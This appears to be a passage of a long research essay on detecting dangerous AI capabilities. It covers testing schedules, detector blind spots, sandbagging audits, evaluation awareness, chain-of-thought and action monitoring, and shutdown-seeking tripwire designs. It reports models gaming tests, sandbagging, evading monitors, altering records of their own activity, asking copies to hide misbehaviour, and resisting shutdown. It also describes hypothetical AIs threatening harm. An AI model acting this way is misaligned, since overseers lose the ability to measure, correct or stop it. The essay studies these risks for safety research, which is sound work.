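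Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because testing every three months had led its teams to prioritize frequency over thoroughness. The change is reasonable if the extra time raises the hit rate. Suppose tests run every i months and each catches a dangerous model with probability h, independently of earlier tests. In the worst case, the model becomes dangerous just after a test, and the average wait for detection is i/h months. That wait is 7.5 months both for tests every 3 months with a 40% hit rate and for tests every 6 months with an 80% hit rate.

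The fourfold rule triggers tests sooner when progress speeds up, which a fixed calendar does not. Anthropic's example of normal progress is a ninefold yearly rise in effective compute. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last 9.8 months, and tests every 6 months would leave at least 3.8 months to respond. If progress were twice as fast, at 81-fold a year, the buffer would last only 4.9 months, and a model could pass through it between two 6-monthly tests. The fourfold rule would trigger a test after 3.8 months, about a month before the buffer ran out. Anthropic also kept a calendar rule because it had no good way to measure the gains from better prompts, tools and later training.

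Anthropic's July 2026 policy, still current in December, sets deadlines for publishing an analysis rather than fixed points for testing. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, even if the model became capable of posing those risks much earlier.

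### What more testing buys

The warning-time formula assumes that the first test after an AI system crosses the alarm level will detect the crossing. In 2024, Bova and colleagues dropped this assumption and modeled how far testers will underestimate danger and how late they will notice that a system has crossed a threshold.

In the model, all dangers lie on a single scale, with a range of tests along it that each check for a particular level of danger. A test for a level that the AI hasn't reached never comes back positive, so there are no false alarms. The testers estimate the AI's level as the highest that any test has demonstrated. The results of new tests are independent of the results of old ones.

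Let k be the sensitivity of the tests, the rate at which they detect danger per unit of the scale. If k is the same everywhere, the chance that the estimate falls short of the true level by more than g units is e^(−kg), and the average shortfall soon settles at about 1/k. Doubling the sensitivity therefore halves the average shortfall. It also squares the chance of missing a crossing altogether, so a 10% chance becomes 1%.

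Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a danger scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and danger that rises by one unit per time step. One group of testers is four times as sensitive as the other. The sensitive group detects that danger has crossed the threshold after 0.5 steps on average, and the other group after 1.5. Even the weaker group has only about a 10% chance of never noticing, because it gets many chances as danger keeps rising. Setting k to 2 for the sensitive group and 0.5 for the other reproduces these results.

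The result changes if testing drops off beyond level 6, perhaps because nobody has had the money to design harder tests. The sensitive group then misses the crossing about 10% of the time and the weaker group 40%. If the threshold itself lies beyond the well-tested range, both groups miss it more than 80% of the time. But if testers test only at high levels, they can't see danger approaching and may be unprepared when it arrives. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. They also find that starting late is expensive, because testers must then build more tests in less time and with less idea of where to aim them.

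In a simulation of a competitive market, developers test heavily at first and then cut back. Their estimates of the danger become more accurate for a while, then suddenly much less accurate just past the threshold. A good record in the early years could therefore mislead people into thinking they understood the danger.

These results come from hypothetical tests. Bova and colleagues say that k is hard to work out for any real test and that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The model also leaves out false alarms, which makes testing look better than it is, since a detector that sounded for everything would get a perfect score. Still, the model shows that a detector's past accuracy is poor evidence about levels of danger for which it has few tests.

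### When the hit rate falls as ability rises

All these calculations become unreliable if the model can learn to beat the test. Developers can measure a hit rate only on models they know to be dangerous, meaning those they built for the purpose or have already caught. A more capable model may be harder to catch, so a measured rate of 80% may not apply to it.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that 20% of models are now dangerous and the test still wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. With a hit rate of 80%, a model that isn't flagged has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the true hit rate has fallen to 5%, that chance is 21%, slightly higher than the 20% before the test. An alarm would then be mildly reassuring, since only 11% of flagged models would be dangerous. Developers who still believed the hit rate was 80% would misinterpret both results, and they couldn't discover the mistake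 from the test scores.

Repeated tests can still miss a dangerous model if it gets better at evading them. If each test has a 40% chance of catching the model, independently of the others, ten tests will all miss it only 0.6% of the time. But if the first test has a 40% chance and each later test is half as likely to succeed as the one before, even an endless series will miss it about 39% of the time. Most of the chance of detection then comes in the first few tests, which is a strong reason to start testing early.

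Researchers have some evidence that hit rates fall in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists hidden capabilities and undetected evaluation awareness among the limitations of its case for safety.

### Five detectors with one weakness

Using several detectors reduces missed detections only if the detectors miss different models. If five detectors each catch 50% of dangerous models and their misses are independent, a dangerous model gets past all five about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so together they catch 97%. But if the same half of dangerous models fools every detector, the five together still catch only 50%.

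Even a modest shared weakness limits the share of dangerous models that several detectors can catch together. Suppose that 20% of dangerous models can evade all five detectors, and that the detectors miss independently of one another on the other 80%. If each detector still catches 50% of all dangerous models, the five together catch about 79%. Adding a hundred more detectors with the same weakness could not raise that figure above 80%.

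More detectors also produce more false alarms. If each of five independent detectors wrongly flags 10% of safe models, 41% of safe models will set off at least one. Developers could instead respond only when at least two detectors flag a model, which would catch 81% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 8% of safe ones. Five mediocre detectors would then do about as well as the single good test in the first illustration, provided they really were independent.

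Detectors are more likely to be independent if they rely on different evidence. In 2024 Anthropic described a planned system for detecting misuse, in which a cheap model might scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. This saves money and cuts false alarms, but the stronger model never checks conversations that the cheap one fails to flag, and two models from the same developer may miss the same things. The company's security plans also included decoys such as fake model weights. A phrase that gets misuse past both scanning models would not help a thief tell real weights from fake ones.

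Developers can check for shared weaknesses by running all their detectors on the same set of models built to be dangerous. If five detectors each catch half the models and their misses are independent, about 3 models in every 100 should escape all five. A much larger number would reveal a common blind spot. Even a good result would apply only to the tricks the developers thought to build into those models. A capable system could look for a single trick that works on every detector, such as recognising when it is being tested.

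## Systems that hide what they can do

An AI system can evade several detectors with one trick only if it has the necessary skills and some reason to use them. Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that leading models have many of these skills. There is much less evidence that models hide an ability when nobody has told or trained them to.

A capability test can mislead for four reasons, and only sandbagging involves a model holding back on purpose.

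| Cause | What it requires of the model | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Nothing | The score is too low because testers left out a useful prompt, tool or technique |
| Cheating | The skill to find a loophole and a tendency to use it | The score depends on how testers count the cheating |
| Evaluation awareness | The ability to tell a test from ordinary use | The score may be right, but good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere |
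| Sandbagging | The skill to fail convincingly, and an instruction, training or a goal that leads the model to do so | The score is too low, and better prompts may not raise it |

Testers can't tell from a score alone whether a model underperformed, or why. A model that solves 40% of a set of hacking problems might be doing its best, or it might be able to solve 80% with better tools or a different motive. If testers elicited its abilities poorly, they can usually fix that with more effort, but a model that is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) might adapt to whatever they try next. The argument that a capable system could bypass tripwires applies only to models that sandbag to serve their own goals.

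### Too much cheating to measure

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model sometimes obtained hidden information about the expected answers.

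METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimated time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Discarding them left no data for several informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours).

None of these methods gives the right answer. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the model look too weak, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it may not have. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, so a fourfold safety buffer would be too small to cover the uncertainty. That gap is 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time that METR found for the period since 2023.

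METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It relied on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was probably the best evidence available, but a trend is a poor substitute for a test here, because the most important model to catch is one that has jumped ahead of the trend. The assessment was also not fully independent, since OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

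A model may cheat simply because its training rewarded finding the answer by any method, even if it doesn't consider how its score will be used. METR thinks prompts and the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so better tests might solve part of the problem.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. In one hacking test, which a setup mistake had made impossible to solve, a model tried to cheat so persistently that it triggered a security alert in AISI's systems. The attempts did no damage, and no information leaked.

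### Deliberate underperformance

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that models could lower their performance to match a weaker system's. That year, other researchers found strategic scheming in scenarios they had built for the purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites these results as evidence that models already had many of the skills needed for sandbagging. The results didn't show that a model would sandbag in an ordinary test.

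Sandbagging is hard to study in a model that may or may not be doing it, because nobody knows what the model's true score should be. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this in 2024 by training "password-locked" models, which do badly unless the prompt contains a particular password. Researchers can use the password to measure a model's full ability, then check how much of that ability other people can recover without it. A password-locked model is only a stand-in for a sandbagging model, because it has no motive for failing.

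Taylor and colleagues at AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI used this method in a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models. Two were password-locked, and each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test. The other three were not sandbagging, but the red team could give them odd behaviors, such as switching languages, to make detection harder. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

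The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging. It then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified three of the five incorrectly.

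Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average, and one or none right about 19% of the time. The blue team's score of one out of five therefore gives no sign that it could tell the models apart, though it doesn't prove that the team was worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a hit rate from ten models (they also ran a practice game with five simpler ones) and a single blue team.

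| Detector | What it caught | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading answers and trying prompts | Mostly worked on the simple models in the practice game | Missed sandbagging in the final game and raised many false alarms |
| Probes for deception | Correctly pointed to one sandbagging model on many tests | Innocent habits set them off, and the team found the results hard to interpret and trust |
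| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored the full ability of every sandbagging model | Sometimes raised the scores of innocent models too |
| Training on other tests, or training against refusals | Did not reliably reveal sandbagging | Left hidden abilities hidden |

Reading the models' answers failed because the locked models convincingly imitated weaker ones. This is a problem for outside testers, who often can't examine a model's internal activity or train it. After the game, the two teams tried several more methods together. Some looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues found no strong evidence that these methods would have let the blue team win.

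### Recovering an ability by further training

The success of training matters more for capability thresholds than the blue team's overall score suggests. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold needs to know what the model can do. If a little training brings out its full ability, the developer can measure that ability without working out whether the model was hiding it.

Detecting sandbagging is harder, because a higher score after training could mean either that the training unlocked an ability the model was hiding or that it taught an honest model how to do the test. A developer who can't tell which happened may still choose the right safeguards for the model's abilities, but not learn that the model was deceptive.

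Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, but they expect password-locked models to be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning. A model that understood what the training was for might try to resist it, but it might have to reason about its strategy, and a monitor could read that reasoning. The red team's models had no such reasoning because the team had built the underperformance directly into them.

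Training also needs a correct example. The blue team could use up to sixteen, which it took from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. Testers of the world's strongest model have no stronger model to take examples from, and the most dangerous tasks may have no human expert who can supply an answer either. Because training on other tests didn't work, testers would need a suitable example for each ability they wanted to check. All the tests in the game also had clear right answers, which a task such as planning an attack over several weeks seldom has.

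### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness distorts tests of a model's tendencies more than tests of its capabilities, because a model that behaves well only when it knows it is being tested will pass them. It doesn't necessarily lower a capability score, since the model may try harder, as students usually do in an exam. But it also lets a model sandbag in tests and still work at full strength for its users.

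Anthropic looks for signs of this awareness in its models' reasoning. These signs were about 30% more common in Claude Mythos Preview than in Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the newer model's system card. Anthropic attributed most of the rise to more frequent refusals and to a change in how the model phrased them. To some extent, the model was noticing that the tests were unrealistic, since the clearest cases came from extreme scenarios, such as one in which testers told the model that a misaligned AI had stolen it, and from scenarios that openly suggested a test.

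A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. The system card for Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic measured this unwritten awareness and tried suppressing the model's internal representations of it. Suppressing them lets testers check whether a model's good behaviour depends on suspecting it is being tested.

In the next generation of models, unwritten awareness of being graded appears to be common in some settings. Anthropic examined coding exercises that gave its models plenty of opportunity to exploit the grader during training. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes, and in 6% the model was actively exploiting that awareness. The awareness almost never appeared in the models' written reasoning.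 It affected how they presented their work, for example by leading them to add reassuring remarks about transparency, but did not change the code.

By late 2026, models also often openly suspected that they were being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of episodes, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how its work will be graded or rewarded. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

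These percentages measure different things in different models, so they don't form a trend. Even the 96% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same question comes up in that model's ordinary work. A rate of 96% there too would mean the model isn't distinguishing tests from real use, while a rate of 5% would mean it detects tests fairly well. Raising the possibility of a test is also different from concluding that the task is one. Developers would learn more by measuring how often a model correctly identifies whether it is being tested.

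### Written reasoning as a sensor

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can detect tendencies as well as abilities, and can alert a person or block an action before the model takes it. In 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that these monitors did better than monitors that saw only a model's actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on two weaknesses in the model. First, a language model can do only so much computation before it produces the next word, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and build on them, as a person does with long division. If a harmful plan is hard enough, some of it has to appear in writing. Second, the model must lack the control to leave out whatever would give the plan away. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended the method in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*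 (2025), but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and might be fragile.

AISI has since measured both weaknesses. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) presents signs that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

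One of AISI's tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reports. The best earlier model could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. When Astra came out, AISI cautioned that its estimate might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. A model might now be able to form a plan without notes that would once have required a page of them.

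The same study tested how well models can leave something out of their reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. A monitor therefore has a better chance of catching misbehaviour that requires long reasoning.

### Why the sensor is weakening

Better models may be harder to monitor even if nobody intends it. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied the causes in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Models that did this better, as measured by lower perplexity, could do more reasoning without writing it down, and so could models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and training on text from other models could both increase a model's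 control over what it writes.

Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a blog post by draganover, presents further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are strongly correlated. If so, developers face a tradeoff between keeping models easy to monitor and lowering perplexity, which is one of the main ways they improve them.

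In March 2026, OpenAI found that leading models struggled to control their reasoning, and it called this good news. Larger models had slightly more control, but longer thinking and further training after pretraining both reduced it. Six months later, OpenAI reported that Astra had much more control. In reasoning texts between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-5.5 followed instructions about what to write only 1.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and Astra reached 60.9%. These figures come from the Astra system card, which the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes.

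OpenAI attributes the change to a jump in intelligence, but the commentary argues that the drop is too large to fit the earlier trend and suggests that other changes contributed. One possible cause is recurrent depth, a design in which a model passes its internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next word. OpenAI says that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth and that it has done minimal damage. If a design choice caused the change, developers could agree to avoid it, but if the cause is intelligence itself, they would have to give up some progress or find another way to monitor models. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects monitoring models' thoughts to keep getting harder.

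Developers can also make a model's reasoning less reliable for monitoring if they reward or punish the model for what it writes there. Google analysed a small training run in which this had happened, which was not part of any released model. Over the run, the share of reward hacks (tricks that earn a reward without doing the task properly) that the model left out of its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. In a comparable run where the reasoning had no effect on the reward, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these results from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card.

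A little accidental pressure may do less harm. OpenAI discovered that it had graded some models' reasoning by mistake, investigated, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused.

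Training might also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its eventual answer. The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't trained to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to read, and it also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been altered this way. This is the most hopeful result in this area, but it would be more convincing if it held for a leading model with a reason to hide something, because reasoning can be informative about most answers and still omit the most important fact.

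### Watching actions instead

If written reasoning becomes less useful, developers can still monitor what a model does. AISI tested this by telling models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, 凤凰网 reports. The rate for earlier models was below 15%.

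The 45% excludes episodes in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, so it, too, works best on misbehaviour that is difficult to carry out.

OpenAI's results for Astra are more encouraging. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on earlier models, and the monitoring system OpenAI uses reads both actions and reasoning. OpenAI has found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text. When testers told Astra to solve an extra mathematics problem in secret, a monitor looking for such problems always found the work. OpenAI concludes that the danger may be largely confined to tasks that require little reasoning.

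*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that written reasoning can help with a forbidden task without revealing it. For example, someone plotting a revolution can use a notebook that the secret police read, as long as it contains only train times and egg prices. This is a good objection, and the mathematics test doesn't answer it, because the monitor knew what kind of work to look for. In a real plan, most of the steps could also be useful for honest work.

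### What models do without instructions

At the end of 2025, AISI knew of models that could sandbag when prompted, but had no evidence that any had tried to do so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Most of the evidence since then also concerns models following instructions. OpenAI notes that its findings about Astra evading monitors came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them. It adds that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

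In some tests, however, knowing about the monitor was enough for Astra to try to evade it, which OpenAI had not seen in GPT-5.6 Sol. Under these conditions, Astra wrote down disproportionately less of its reasoning when it was doing something it shouldn't. This is an unprompted form of bypass, though it falls well short of a long-term plan to deceive its developers.

Sandbagging is harder to rule out. When instructed to sandbag, Astra did so without alerting a monitor that was looking for it. OpenAI then wrote that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that there are none. Marcus Williams, who works at OpenAI, wrote that it feels as though Astra sometimes does sandbag undetected, but no measurement yet supports or refutes this impression.

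*Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that testers can look for inconsistencies. A model that fails an easy problem after solving several harder ones of the same kind may be sandbagging. This check should catch clumsy sandbagging, and it becomes harder to pass as testers add more varied tests. But the auditing game indicates that a model can also consistently imitate a weaker one.

Other unprompted behaviour has been easier to see. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but that their reasoning remained transparent when they did. METR noted that in some incidents GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, because incidents during hacking tests made it less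 certain.

METR found the discoveries about GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring because OpenAI had noticed the bad behaviour, avoided training the model to conceal it, and told outsiders. METR therefore thought that OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. It would be more worried by a later model that showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection. METR adds that outsiders can't tell from ordinary pre-release tests whether the company's models are becoming better behaved or just harder to catch. To find out, they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

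## Systems designed to trip their own alarm

The alarms described so far are meant to catch systems that may try to evade them. Another proposal is to change the system's goals. Developers would give an AI the final goal of being shut down, meaning that it would pursue shutdown as an end in itself, but would let it reach the off switch only by using the dangerous ability they are worried about. An AI that gained this ability would then use it to switch itself off.

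Conitzer (2026) explains in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that this odd design addresses a weakness in any plan to shut a system down once developers find it has become too capable. By then the system may be able to prevent the shutdown, and almost any other goal would give it a reason to do so.

### A button in a safe

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, give an example in which the dangerous ability is hacking:

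1. Developers give an AI one final goal, which is to shut itself down by pressing a button.
2. They lock the button in a safe, which the AI can open only by cracking cryptographic codes.
3. They offer to open the safe if the AI completes certain tasks.
4. While the AI can't hack, its best way to reach the button is to do the tasks, so it works.
5. If it learns to hack, it cracks the codes, presses the button and shuts down. The developers find it switched off and learn that it has the ability.

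The barrier depends on which ability developers want to detect. To detect an AI that has learned to use the internet, they could put the shutdown procedure on a website. To detect one that has learned to disobey, they could order it not to shut down.

This design removes the first premise of the bypass argument, that the system has aims the alarm would frustrate. Developers no longer need to hide the alarm, because they want the AI to find it, and a cleverer AI will reach the button sooner. But they have to assume that the AI has the shutdown goal they intended and will keep it as it becomes more capable. They also have to make it easier for the AI to get past the barrier than to cause the harm.

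### Earlier versions and claimed benefits

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies an idealised mathematical agent that maximises its total reward. After the agent shuts down, its reward is zero. If it expects 100 more steps with a reward of 0.5 each, staying on is worth 50, so it avoids shutdown. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying on is worth −50, so it shuts itself down as soon as it can.

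Martin and colleagues suggested using this as a tripwire, because nobody would have to specify or enforce a condition for shutdown. They admitted that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

The forum post *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* (Zhang, 2023) named the idea after a cartoon character whose ultimate goal is to stop existing. In this version, the barrier is a set of puzzles. Solving a puzzle slightly outside the AI's assigned subject could reveal that it had begun to think about other things. Another puzzle could be invisible to any AI that didn't understand its own situation, so solving it would reveal that understanding. Zhang also raises the moral concern that an AI with feelings might suffer from wanting not to exist.

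Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits for the approach. The first is that shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. Developers could define shutdown as computing use below a certain level and train an AI to seek it by rewarding the AI whenever it presses a shutdown button.

The second benefit is that a successful shutdown ends the AI's activity, so it can't keep using resources to make sure it succeeded. By contrast, an AI with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips might make a million in case it had miscounted, and then use still more resources to check. An AI with the goal of shutting down is also unlikely to believe wrongly that it has succeeded, since it must be running to believe anything.

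The third benefit is the tripwire, which could keep working after release without anyone watching the AI. If the goal holds, this would largely solve sandbagging, because even an AI that could fail a hacking test on purpose would have no reason to leave the safe closed.

### Seeking shutdown or being indifferent to it

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers rewarding an AI for shutting down when people press a button, and explains why the size of the reward matters. Suppose the AI's job is worth 10 to it if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. By deceiving people, it can change that chance to 10% or 90%, but this reduces the value of the job to 9. If shutdown is worth less than 7.75 to the AI, it gains by making a press less likely. If shutdown is worth more than 10.25, it gains by making a press more likely. If shutdown is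 worth exactly 10, either deception leaves it worse off.

Soares and colleagues explored ways to make an AI indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button. Designers of a shutdown-seeking AI instead make it value shutdown above everything else.

Goldstein and Robinson concede that indifference avoids the incentive to manipulate people, but they think its precise balance would be much harder to train. Theorems in Thornley (2024), *The shutdown problem*, lend this some support, suggesting that agents that meet a few innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even to their own detriment.

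More recent experiments make indifference look more feasible. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid games to collect coins without favouring longer or shorter games. The agents came close to the best possible scores for both coin collection and indifference to game length. Thorstad objects that this indifference makes them less useful. If an agent can press a button to extend a game from two moves to five and collect more coins, it still chooses the short game half the time.

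However, an indifferent AI does not work as an alarm, because it has no particular reason to shut itself down if it learns to hack. People have to discover the ability some other way.

### Conitzer's two sandboxes

Conitzer proposes putting the AI inside two nested sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any AI capable enough to be worrying can break out of it, and the off switch is between the two. The AI's main goal is to shut down quickly and without much effect on the world. Its secondary goal is to help people through a restricted channel, such as text messages.

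Every dangerous ability should give the AI a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, developers could set up a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it, and tell the AI the address. This would detect an AI that had gained internet access, and perhaps one that could persuade a person to visit the site. Puzzles about what other people are thinking could detect an AI that was becoming good at manipulation, as long as solving them was easier than manipulating a real person.

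Conitzer gives an informal proof that people using this design would never create a dangerous AI if four assumptions hold:

- For every dangerous combination of abilities, some weaker combination is enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI whose abilities lie between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI immediately breaks out and presses the button.
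- People then stop building stronger AI.

The proof is that an AI at the intermediate level would have shut down, and people would have stopped there. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and offers the proof mainly to show what could go wrong. Any early alarm needs the first two assumptions, and the last depends on people. The design adds the third, which removes the need to outwit an AI that is hiding its abilities.

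The method might still help if developers overlooked a dangerous ability, because the AI might first develop another ability that let it reach the button. Developers could also combine the method with other safety methods, including training that makes the AI's secondary goal as harmless as possible.

### Instilling the goal

The researchers who proposed these designs did not train an AI to test them. The third assumption may also be hard to satisfy. Commenting on *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson's 2023 forum draft, the writer Gwern argued that an AI trained on many tasks would learn to press the button only in the small training world where doing so earned a reward, and would recognise when it was elsewhere and ignore the button.

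Goldstein replied that developers can give agents built on language models a goal in plain English. Some evidence suggests that this works. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over every other reduced its rate to 2%.

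These results show that instructions can have a large effect, but obeying a shutdown instruction is different from having shutdown as a goal. They also illustrate one of Conitzer's worries, that a model trained to complete its tasks might delay shutting down until it has finished them.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that an AI can also go badly wrong if its training treats steps toward a goal as valuable in themselves. In one video game, an agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung because its training had rewarded it for getting there. Similarly, if an AI earns 100 points for shutting down and 1 point for every minute it spends beside the open safe, it will earn more by standing there for two hours than by shutting down. Rewarding only the shutdown avoids this problem, but the AI may then learn more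 slowly.

Even "shutdown" is hard to define. Gwern asked which of a model's copies and modified versions would count as "itself". Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an AI that identified with all its copies might try to destroy the world to get rid of them. An AI that considered splitting in two a kind of death might copy itself in order to die.

Developers might not notice that they had failed to instil the goal of shutdown. An AI that could hack but didn't care about shutdown would leave the safe closed, just like one that couldn't hack. Developers could check by occasionally leaving the safe open. If the AI noticed and didn't press the button, it would lack the goal. If it pressed the button, it might have the goal, or it might be pretending because it expected the developers to switch it back on after the test. Goldstein and Robinson say their approach doesn't really help with a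 treacherous turn or with an AI whose desires change.

### Threats and manipulation

Soares and colleagues warn that an AI that wants to be shut down but can't press its own shutdown button might deliberately cause harm to convince its programmers to press it.

Suppose the AI wants to shut down as soon as possible. It could get there in 10 hours by finishing its assigned job, or in one hour by behaving so badly that someone switched it off, so it would misbehave. Goldstein and Robinson suggest a "slow shutdown" for misbehavior, in which people cut the AI's computing power until it can barely run and only later switch it off. If this took 50 hours, the AI would shut down sooner by doing its job.

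They also argue that developers can learn from such failures. If an AI that should be drawing cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, developers can shut it down and give the next version a better environment. This is a good reply when the harm is a nuisance, but a much weaker one if the AI's first attempt could kill people or do so much damage that nobody would dare to make it wait 50 hours.

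A commenter on the forum draft explained that threatening people could get an AI shut down, which would stop an ordinary AI from achieving its goal but is what a shutdown-seeking AI is trying to bring about. Another commenter thought people should commit to shutting the AI down as soon as it made a plausible threat. They would lose the AI's work, but it would have no reason to carry out the threat. This should work if the AI threatens before it acts, but it might decide that doing harm is more convincing than a threat.

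The draft also proposed separate buttons for a "happy" shutdown, which the AI would want, and a "sad" one, which it would want to avoid. People could then threaten a misbehaving AI with the sad shutdown. But this would give the AI a reason to disable the sad button, so the original bypass problem would return.

The most dangerous case is an AI that can hurt people through its permitted channel but can't open the safe, such as a brilliant manipulator that is bad at cryptography. Conitzer answers that the inner sandbox is then too strong and needs another way out. That is right in principle, but the reply to the manipulation objection then works only if developers have thought of every dangerous ability.

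### Restarts and successors

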